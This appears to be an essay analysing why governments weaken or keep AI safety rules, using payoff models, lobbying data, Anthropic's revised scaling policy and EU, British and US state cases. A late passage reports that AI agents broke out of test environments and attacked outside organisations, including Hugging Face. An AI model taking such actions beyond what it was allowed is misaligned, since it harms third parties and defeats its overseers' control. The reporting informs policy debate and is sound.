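The top row also depends on the government enforcing the rule if the risk proves high. If nothing binds the government, it will still give way to an unprepared developer, whether the risk proves high or low. The developer can then expect 50 if it stays unprepared and at most 25 if it prepares, whatever the value of p. So learning doesn't make the threat of enforcement credible, though the government will face that problem less often.

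A contingent rule requires less commitment than a rigid one, because it has to bind the government only after bad news. With many small developers, it could even work without formal commitment, if p is low enough and all of them expect enforcement after bad news. But another outcome, in which no developer prepares and the government gives way, is also possible.

### Evidence the rule's authors would have named

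When a government relaxes a rule and cites new evidence, it helps to ask whether the rule's drafters would have named that kind of evidence in advance as a reason to relax it. For a duty to test models for dangerous skills, they would probably have named repeated tests that found none, or safeguards that held up under attack. They are unlikely to have named developers' failure to begin complying. Late technical standards, one of the difficulties in the EU, are an intermediate case because they are a good reason to give companies more time but are not evidence about the danger.

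Regulators should be most suspicious of evidence that developers can create by doing nothing and evidence that only developers hold. If a clause relaxed the rule whenever too few companies were ready, for example, companies would have a reason to stay unready. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, the limit changes with the regulator's belief about safety, so a company's investment or complaints should matter only if they reveal something about safety.

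A government that only ever relaxes its rules may still be learning honestly. An honest regulator can't expect its estimate of the risk to fall on average, because if it did, it should lower the estimate now. But it can expect many small pieces of good news and a rare piece of very bad news. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, there is an 80% chance that the bad news never comes, so honest learning would usually produce a run of relaxations. How a government responds to bad news is better evidence of whether it is learning. The Trump administration's turn toward testing after Anthropic's Mythos model proved skilled at hacking looks like learning, and it was a move toward more oversight.

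The test will sometimes reject a genuine lesson. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), an essay by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, recalls that in the early days of steam trains, officials worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the danger of exploding boilers. If those officials had listed the relevant evidence in advance, they would have listed the wrong things. Similarly, the drafters of the EU's AI Act began in 2020 by sorting AI systems according to where people used them, then had to add duties based on capabilities once ChatGPT and similar models could be used in every sector. They were right to respond, even though nobody had listed that trigger. So evidence that passes the test makes learning a likely explanation, but evidence that fails it only shifts the burden of proof to the government.

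### Rules built to change

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue from this uncertainty that law should be adaptable. They reject the choice between acting now with the wrong rules and waiting until it's too late, because it assumes that legislators have only one chance. They consider changing the rules after learning more "a crucial feature" of regulating anything that keeps changing. They also think the usual failure is that rules survive even when the evidence suggests changing them, whereas economists worry that regulators will relax rules too readily. Rules tend to persist because agreement is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability.

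Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, makes a more specific proposal in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act* (2025). Responding to a call by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, for a pause on the Act, he objects that a pause would leave the law just as rigid. He would have regulators collect data on the law's effects and set thresholds, such as a number of reported incidents or a level of compliance costs for small firms, beyond which legislators would have to revise it. The Act has yearly reviews, and the European Commission can adjust technical details, but he considers the process slow and often politicized, with the Commission as gatekeeper.

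Schrepel's thresholds would make the law a contingent rule. His incident threshold meets the test above better than his cost threshold because companies can exaggerate their costs, though they can also hide incidents. A pause with no thresholds isn't contingent on anything. Regulators learn from waiting only if somebody runs the tests in the meantime. Developers also learn from a pause that the law's dates can move.

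The main objection to flexible rules is that a government can use them to disguise backing away from its commitments. *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information* (Canzoneri 1984) describes the equivalent problem for a central bank. When the money supply grows faster than the bank announced, the bank says that the public wants to hold more money and that it is only keeping prices stable. Critics suspect it of creating inflation to raise employment, but they can't tell whether they are right because the bank's forecast of money demand is private.

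A government's threat to enforce is less credible if it can pass off backing down as a response to new evidence. Suppose that backing down in front of an unprepared industry gains a government 30, but doing so openly loses it 35 in public trust, so its threat to enforce is credible. Now suppose it can falsely announce that the risk has proved low, losing nothing if people believe the announcement and 35 if they don't. If the chance that they believe it is more than one in seven, the expected loss is below 30 and the threat is no longer credible. A government with an excellent reputation could be the most tempted to do this, because people would be most likely to believe it.

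Developers will adjust for this too. If the risk has an even chance of proving low, they will prepare only if they think the government would falsely claim good news less than about 41% of the time. Above that rate, they expect the rule to lapse, even though it looked contingent on what regulators learn.

A government can't use learning as cover for relaxing a rule if outsiders can see the evidence. The rule can then specify a response to each possible finding, and people can check whether the government followed it, so the rule can be flexible without losing credibility. This is difficult for frontier AI because governments have reason to keep the most relevant results secret, such as how much a model helps with a cyberattack or a weapon, and companies initially hold much of the evidence. People also start with very different estimates of the risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a study in which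 experts and forecasters at the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by a factor of about 100 on extreme risks from AI. The same test results could therefore reassure one official and alarm another, even if both are sincere.

If the results can't be published, legislators could choose the triggers and let an independent body with access to the results decide whether they have been met. This would take less power away from elected politicians than letting a regulator set the rules, and it would still make it harder for them to falsely claim that new evidence justified relaxing a rule. But it would not force them to enforce the rule if the body reported that the risk was high.

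## The view that industry power or rivalry explains weak rules

Industry power and foreign rivalry can each lead to weak AI rules without a government going back on its own plan. A government may learn that AI models are dangerous and want a strict rule as much as it ever did, but companies may have become strong enough to block it. Or it may hold back because a strict rule at home would give a foreign rival the lead. In both cases the rules are weaker than officials would have liked, which can look like time inconsistency from outside.

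### The race to learn before the industry gains power

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes the regulation of a new technology as a race. Like Gans, he assumes that people find out what a technology does mainly by using it, so legislators learn what to require only as the industry grows. But growth also gives companies political power, and by the time legislators know the right rule, they may be unable to impose it. Gans's model treats society's ability to reverse its use of AI as fixed, whereas in Callander's account the government's ability to reverse it shrinks every year.

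Callander follows the economist Mancur Olson in thinking that interest groups are a better guide to political outcomes than opinion polls. Officials need votes, so they listen to groups that can deliver them and can ignore voters who will never choose a candidate because of AI. How many votes a group can deliver depends on how many people work in the industry and its supply chain, how sympathetic the public is, how much money the group has, and whether its voters live where the electoral system makes their votes matter. A very valuable company with few employees and a bad reputation may therefore have less influence than one would expect from its share price.

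Callander doesn't formalise the race between learning and industry power, but a small invented example shows how growth can affect it. Suppose the industry has size 1 in its first year, legislators know what to require once total use over the years reaches 10, and the industry can block any rule once its size reaches 6. If the industry doubles every year, total use passes 10 in the fourth year, when its size is already 8 and it can block the rule. If it grows by half each year, legislators learn enough in the fifth year, when its size is only about 5 and it can't block the rule. Slower growth delays learning but delays the industry's power by more, because knowledge builds up over the years while power in this example depends only on current size.

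Legislators could also win against the fast-growing industry if it needed a size of 9 to block them, and Callander's remedies work in roughly this way. One is to put an independent agency in charge of regulating AI, which a bare majority of US senators would find hard to undo. Companies might win over the agency, but he thinks this is less likely if it is new and deals only with AI. He suggests that finance would look different if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the abuses of the 2000s. A smaller step is to assign AI to one existing agency in advance, so that companies can't shop around for a friendly one. Another remedy is to keep the sources of influence in separate firms, for instance by stopping the richest part of the industry from merging with the part that has many jobs and a popular message. Callander hopes that a divided industry would also reveal more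 of what it knows, as rival companies lobby against each other.

Early companies may also use their influence against competitors by lobbying for standards that suit their own technology. Later entrants then have a reason to copy the established approach, even if a safer or better one exists.

A central bank can commit to low inflation because everyone knows roughly what low inflation is. In Callander's account, legislators don't yet know the right AI rule, so they can't commit to it and instead decide early who will have the power to write it.

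His story also fails the second condition of the worked model's five-part test, which is that the government later did better by dropping its rule. His policymaker would still gain by imposing the rule but can no longer do so. The story doesn't require developers to foresee anything either, because the industry would gain power just as fast if every company expected strict enforcement and prepared for it.

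### What AI companies spend on politics

Money is the easiest of Callander's sources of power to count. Nvidia ($2.15 million), Anthropic ($2.11 million) and OpenAI ($1.53 million) each reported record federal lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, puts the combined total at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. The totals differ because the companies report under different legal definitions of lobbying.

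Campaign spending was far larger. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million on the midterm elections, and Public First, which wants stricter oversight, says it spent more than $63 million (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). Federal filings up to 20 October show that groups on both sides spent about $78.5 million, about 74% of it in primaries (UA.News, *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, citing CNBC's count).

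These sums fund opposing sides. Leading the Future's donors include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, while Anthropic has backed the other side. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, and Anthropic supports the stricter state laws. The industry is therefore already divided in the way Callander hopes for, at least on whether states should regulate AI.

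Leading the Future copied its method from the crypto industry, which is Callander's example of a young industry turning wealth into influence. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that the group's advertisements discuss issues such as immigration and may not mention AI. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, though many had safe seats. Public First backed 17, of whom ten won. In the most expensive contest, a New York primary, Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and he lost.

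It's hard to say what the industry's political spending has achieved. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertising for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Two thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. So the industry has money but lacks public sympathy, and it may lack local support where it builds. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) also reports that the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June over cybersecurity, which we wouldn't expect if the companies had already won the contest over regulation.

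Industry power may do more to explain why Congress has passed no frontier law than why a government would abandon one. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a minority can stop it. Repeal usually needs 60 votes too, so once a law has passed, its opponents are better off pressing for weak enforcement.

### When lobbying changes what the government wants

Callander's policymaker cares about the public but also has to be re-elected. If companies can offer her support, she may come to prefer a weaker rule while still believing that the strict one is better for the country. Industry power and time inconsistency can then become parts of the same explanation.

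The first payoff table in the worked model shows how industry power can create time inconsistency. If the developer has prepared, society gets 70 when the government enforces the rule and 50 when it relaxes it. Relaxing the rule for an unprepared developer gives 40. Suppose the official shares these values but also gets political support worth 25 to her if she relaxes the rule. She will now relax it even for a prepared developer, because 50 plus 25 is more than 70. The developer expects this and doesn't prepare, so the official ends up with 40 plus 25, or 65. She would have got 70 by binding herself to enforce the rule at the start. The company's political spending gives her a reason to relax the rule later, just as houses built on a flood plain give a government a reason to protect them.

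But if the support is worth 35 to her, she ends up with 75 and doesn't want to be bound. She announced a rule she never expected to keep, and only the public, still at 40, loses. An insulated regulator might still be a good idea, but officials have no self-interested reason to create one, and the case for it depends on distrusting them.

Lobbyists can also change an official's mind by telling her something true about the rule's costs, in which case she has learned something. A lobbying disclosure doesn't distinguish between these cases. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that it doesn't show that a decision changed, either.

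### Why rivals cut corners

Rivalry between companies or countries can keep rules weak even if nobody lobbies and nobody's preferences change. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing towards a large prize. At each step, both earn something from the AI they already have. A safe developer pays 1 per step for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at speed 1.5. The first to finish takes the prize, or they split it if they tie. If an unsafe developer wins, there is some chance of a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

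In the paper's examples, the prize is 10,000, a safe developer takes 100 steps to finish the race, and the developers share a market worth 4 at each step. With a 50% chance of disaster, the formulas give each developer the following average payoff per step.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Each developer in the model does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Both are therefore unsafe and get 38.5, although they would get 51 if both were safe. This prisoner's dilemma holds whenever the chance of disaster is between about 34% and 67%. Between about 67% and 78%, a developer does better by being safe if its rival is also safe. But a developer that wrongly expects its rival to be safe loses so much that developers in the model still drift towards being unsafe.

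When the risk of disaster is below 34%, the two developers are jointly better off if both are unsafe. But the only harm the model counts from a disaster is the developers' lost winnings. If we include harm to the public, safety is worth having at much lower levels of risk. The model also gives the whole prize to whoever finishes first, however narrowly, so it probably exaggerates what a company would lose by spending a few weeks on tests.

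The same table can describe two governments that each choose between a strict rule and a loose one. Each prefers the loose rule at the start and still prefers it later, so time plays no part in the problem. A government in this position wouldn't think a strict rule was its best plan, even on the day it announced the rule, unless it expected the other government to follow.

In a race, binding only yourself is therefore a mistake. In the worked model, a government raised society's payoff from 40 to 70 by binding itself, but a racer that does so while its rival stays free reduces its own payoff from 38.5 to 0.6.

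### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety policy shows how one company weighed this. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, set capability levels at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Anthropic pledged to pause development if it couldn't have them ready in time. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the company's existing safeguards in place whatever others do. The more demanding measures have become recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following unilaterally". It promises to delay a highly capable model for safety reasons in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, the promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor at that level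 can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Version 3.4, published in July, still included an appendix of commitments tied to competitors.

One reason Anthropic gave was that if it paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added that the capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, because its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge but longer studies couldn't settle whether they were dangerous. It also pointed to a political climate hostile to regulation and to safeguards that no company could build alone. It cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

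In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, describes enormous pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities, because declaring otherwise would have triggered a costly pause with little benefit to the public. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by one developer as an opportunity, and he doesn't expect them to cooperate. In Han's model, such a company could be one that puts the chance of disaster at 20%. It expects a payoff of about 62 if everybody races and 51 if everybody is careful, so it would refuse even a perfectly enforceable pact.

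Critics reply that the pledge was worthless if Anthropic could withdraw it. In comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one person recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Another said the change broke a promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who promised what, and that the policy had always allowed for revision.

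The history supports both sides to some extent. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the policy's escape clause widened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any competitor about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under the third, Anthropic starts from the lower level of protection and goes further only if others do or if it is clearly ahead. Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept, but they worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding the risk reports that Anthropic introduced. They also argue that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

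Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies, thinks the pledge failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. But Gallagher also points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic answered California's SB 53 with a separate, much thinner document that attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. Rivalry is a weaker excuse there because the law also covers Anthropic's American competitors.

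I think rivalry explains most of the change, since competitors were a reason not to pause alone in both 2023 and 2026. Part of it may be time inconsistency. A strong pledge can attract staff and goodwill, but once people have joined the company or defended it in public, keeping the pledge is as hard as before and brings less benefit. If the critics are right that people relied on the pledge, Anthropic had a motive to make it in 2023 and to withdraw it in 2026, without any change in its aims.

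### What a commitment can do about rivalry

In Han's model the remedy is a pact that takes effect only if both developers join. Either may refuse and race without penalty, but a developer that joins and then cheats loses speed. In the paper's examples, the penalty leaves the cheat at half the speed of an honest rival. Han and colleagues find that such pacts make developers safer where safety is in their joint interest. The pacts also avoid the harm done by penalising all unsafe behaviour where the risk is low and fast development benefits everybody.

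A national law binds all companies under one government at once, so none loses ground to a domestic competitor by complying. An independent regulator makes that law harder to abandon, which helps when companies are waiting for the government to give way. Neither does much about developers in other countries. Even a government that wants strict rules and has bound itself to enforce them will feel pressure to loosen them if it expects a foreign rival to race ahead, and if it can't loosen them, it may lose the race. There is also no obvious third party to punish a state that cheats on an agreement. Han and colleagues mention the European Union and the United Nations as possible enforcers, but neither can easily slow down an American or Chinese developer.

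Governments could instead write strict rules that take effect once a rival adopts equivalent ones. These rules would depend on what others do rather than on how dangerous the models are. Their weakness is that a rival's compliance is hard to verify. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether its own conditions apply, and a government would find it even harder to check secret work in another country.

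Domestic commitment still matters to such a deal, because a state will accept limits only if it expects the other side to keep them. A government that can repeal its AI rules whenever it likes gives other states little reason to expect that.

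## Which rules governments changed, and why

If sunk investment turns governments against their own safety rules, we would expect the people who wrote a rule to drop it, and to do so where companies have spent the most. If governments simply disagree with their predecessors, we would expect newcomers to office to drop it. If regulators are learning, we would expect them to tighten rules after bad news as well as loosen them after good news. Europe, Britain and several American states have made enough decisions since 2024 to check these predictions, though the cases are few and most have more than one cause.

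### Europe delays its rules for high-risk uses

The clearest example of a delayed AI rule concerns everyday uses of AI. Under the EU's AI Act, a system is high-risk if, for example, it helps decide who gets a job or a loan, or is a safety component in a lift or a medical device. Providers must test such systems, document them and let people oversee them. The European Parliament and the national governments adopted the Act in June 2024 and set these duties to begin in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products.

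On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 heads of large European companies asked the European Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the high-risk duties and the duties on general-purpose models, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank, reported that Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause and that a Czech deputy minister wanted breathing space for companies.

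The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said there would be no pause and no grace period, Reuters reported in *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). He was promising less than it seemed. In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), he explained that legislators had written the deadlines into law and the Commission's job was to enforce them. He also mentioned a simplification package planned for later that year. When a journalist asked about an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had reportedly tied a decision on delay to the state of the technical standards, Regnier didn't contradict her.

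In September a second official told members of the Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was not on the table (Euronews, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*, 2025). Eight weeks later, on 19 November, the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties. Virkkunen said the Commission was not "backing down from the rules" and only wanted the standards and guidance to be ready first (TRT World, *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). Both denials were literally true, but a company that took them as a promise to keep the original dates would have been wrong.

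The delay became law on 27 July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, six days before the original deadline. The duties on stand-alone systems now begin in December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those on AI in products begin in August 2028, a year later than planned. In the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators attribute the delay to late standards and the late appointment of national authorities. They argue that keeping the old date would have raised costs unjustifiably, and claim that the change leaves the level of protection as it was.

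A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law, whereas without one it has to guess. According to the journalist at the July briefing, Virkkunen had said that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final, and the standards were not due until the summer of 2026. On that schedule, the duties would have started in the summer of 2027. Legislators chose December 2027, so late standards account for most of the sixteen-month delay. The rest may be a margin for further slippage or a concession to industry.

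Industry pushed for the change. In the week before negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, the heads of ASML, Airbus, Siemens, Mistral AI and other companies warned that Europe was regulating itself out of the AI race (The Week's *Why the EU is rolling back AI restrictions*). The US government had also objected. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) cites an analysis by two campaign groups which found that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. But the pressure was already public in July 2025, when the Commission refused to delay the rules. By November, fewer than nine months remained before the deadline, and the standards still weren't ready.

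In the worked model, a developer stays unprepared and the government gives way, but in Europe much of the missing preparation was the governments' responsibility. Bologa reported in mid-2025 that several countries had not appointed the watchdogs that the Act required. Those governments later voted in the Council to postpone the duties, partly because the watchdogs were late. That looks more like present bias, the habit of putting off a burden as it comes close, than like a government giving way to an industry it had tried to discipline. Companies also have some influence over the timetable because their engineers sit on the committees that write the standards, but nobody has shown that they deliberately slowed the work.

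The Commission's November proposal would have tied the start date of the high-risk rules to a Commission decision that standards or other guidance were adequate. Stand-alone systems would then have had six months to comply and AI in products a year, so the rules could have begun early (CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Parliament and the Council both rejected this approach and chose fixed dates.

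The proposal was a contingent rule, but it depended on paperwork rather than on how dangerous the systems were. It would also have rewarded delay, because a company with experts on a standards committee could have postponed its own deadline, up to a limit, by having them work slowly. With fixed dates, the company gains nothing from a late standard unless it expects legislators to postpone the duties again.

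The delay fits the five conditions for time inconsistency poorly. The legislators of 2024 probably thought the rule was the best available, but Europe has since elected a new Parliament, and Bologa describes the new Commission as committed to competitiveness in a way its predecessor was not. Some of the Act's original supporters opposed reopening it. Margrethe Vestager, who steered it through three years of negotiations, said that reopening it too soon would reduce public trust.

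Private investment, or the lack of it, did not force the change either. Committing to the original date would also probably have given a worse result. Joerg Heidrich, a lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought that date was practically impossible to meet. In the worked model, binding the government does harm when a developer can't get ready however hard it tries, and Europe came close to that situation.

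Critics disagree about how much the delay matters. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only give the EU more time. Campaigners see a lasting loss, partly because most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt.

### The duties on general-purpose models that Europe kept

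The result was different for frontier developers, although the law, the legislators and the lobbying were the same. The duties on general-purpose models began on time in August 2025, even though the company heads who wrote in July 2025 had asked for a pause in those as well. Bologa had thought it most likely that both sets of duties would slip by 12 to 24 months.

When legislators reopened the Act in 2026, they did not change those duties, but they strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces them. It gained sole supervision of certain AI systems built on general-purpose models. For these systems, it can inspect companies, accept binding commitments from them and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand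 documents about the models themselves, test them, order corrective measures and impose fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)).

This comparison helps because many possible causes of the high-risk delay applied to both sets of duties. If general lobbying pressure had been decisive, both should have been delayed. American pressure should have delayed the model duties more than the high-risk ones, since the largest frontier developers are American. Investment was also far larger in frontier models than in software for sorting job applications, yet Europe kept the model duties.

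Two explanations remain, and the record is consistent with both. The first is that companies were better prepared to follow the rules for general-purpose models. Developers of those models had a code of practice, which more than a thousand stakeholders helped draft and the Commission published in July 2025, while providers of high-risk systems were still waiting for standards. The second is that the high-risk duties burden more of Europe's own industry. They affect European manufacturers that put AI into products, such as Airbus and Siemens, while the companies that make the most capable general-purpose models are mostly foreign, apart from Mistral. A government that listens mainly to domestic firms would have made the same two choices.

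Governments also have little reason to regret the duties they kept, because a developer can test its models and report incidents while its data centres keep running (see the earlier discussion of sunk investment). We therefore can't infer from Europe's decision whether it would keep a rule that took a popular model off the market.

A legal duty can lapse in practice if it isn't enforced, but so far the AI Office has been active. It sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published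 detailed summaries of their training data.

The questions became more pointed after the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many such incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies do report incidents, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

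The Commission also had to decide how far the Act reaches. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market, and the models in these incidents were still in testing. The Commission could have backed down by adopting that reading, without amending the law. Instead, an official said that the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

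Nobody has yet paid a fine for breaking these duties. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, although the Commission says it has only sent requests and is assessing the answers. An investigation could worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that civil-society groups are urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. A large fine against an American developer would be much stronger evidence of Europe's resolve than the requests.

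### Britain promises a bill

Britain is the closest example of a government abandoning its own plan to regulate frontier AI. The Labour Party won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's legislative plans, repeated the aim. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would follow within a year. It would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, into an arm's-length organisation.

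The UK government has not published an AI bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying it, partly to align with the new American administration. By that summer the government said it wanted a broader bill that would also deal with copyright.

Labour promised the bill and is still in office, so a change of party can't explain why it is missing. The incidents of 2026 rule out the idea that ministers learned the models were harmless. The biggest change by early 2025 was the new government in Washington. Ministers feared that Britain would lose AI companies and an ally's goodwill if it regulated alone, so rivalry explains the missing bill better than the other views do.

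Time inconsistency is also possible, but ministers were still hoping for investment when they put off the bill, so the money they were worried about was not yet sunk. American technology companies announced about £31 billion of spending in Britain later, in September 2025.

Britain never announced a rule in enough detail for companies to prepare for it, which also makes the case hard to judge. The plan for an arm's-length institute is still relevant to the argument for independent regulators, because ministers proposed to give up some control over AI testing and then didn't pass the law needed to do so. A government will only commit itself if it wants to at the time, and by early 2025 the British government had other priorities.

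### New York softens its law and Colorado postpones one

New York weakened its RAISE Act between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law has no release ban and relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports, much like California's. Its maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Hochul presented the result as a common standard with California while the federal government was doing little.

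Time inconsistency doesn't explain why New York's AI bill was softened. The governor and the legislature are separate actors, and Hochul had never adopted the strict version as her own plan. No developer had built anything relying on that version, because it had not become law. The softening was a bargain between officials who disagreed, one of whom was probably more open to the technology companies that lobbied against the bill. The public may still have lost a useful rule, but the legislature kept reporting duties for the largest developers while Washington was threatening to sue states that regulated AI.

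Colorado's law, like Europe's delayed duties, covers everyday uses such as hiring, lending and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, to take effect in February 2026. He attached a letter listing his reservations and asking legislators to improve the law before it took effect. They tried in a special session in August 2025, could not agree, and postponed the start to June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the law with a narrower one focused on telling people about automated decisions and letting them challenge the results. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

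Colorado's case looks the most like a broken plan, since one party controlled the state throughout, Polis was governor at every step, and legislators acted each time as the deadline approached. But Polis stated his objections on the day he signed the law, so they weren't a response to what companies later built. The postponement also seems to have come from a failure to agree on a replacement rather than from a shared wish to let companies off. Businesses that use AI to screen workers and borrowers did complain about the cost of complying, so industry pressure is part of the explanation, and present bias may be too.

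### Rules that grew along with investment

Investment in frontier AI reached a new high in 2026, yet most governments tightened their frontier safety rules. Under the investment view, they should have started to relax them.

Governments changed the rules mainly because of news about AI incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, in an attack involving more than 700 agents, according to ECO. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In October Virkkunen also cited incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent groups that evaluate models, Punto Informatico reported. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of California's frontier law, concludes that risks which were hypothetical when the law passed a year earlier are now documented concerns.

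The drafters of frontier AI rules would surely have named such incidents in advance as a reason to tighten those rules. California's SB 53 exists partly to collect this kind of evidence. Legislators could have locked in bad rules by acting early or left the public exposed by acting late. They required companies to disclose how they manage risks so that later laws would be better informed. Judging by how governments respond to bad news, 2026 is the strongest year so far for the learning view.

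California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. On 18 November 2026 his state published recommendations for much broader legislation, with safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers for the state (Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Newsom thus became stricter as the industry in his state grew. But he leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to carry out the recommendations.

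California, New York and Illinois have each enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new requirements, Illinois's SB 315 also requires developers to undergo an independent compliance audit every year from 2028. California and New York have no such requirement. It's not clear how much the summer's incidents influenced the audit requirement. Illinois had no earlier frontier rule to abandon, so its law mainly shows that record investment did not stop a large state from regulating.

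In Congress, the proposals became much stronger within a few months. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte has not joined, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

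None of the three would override stricter state laws.

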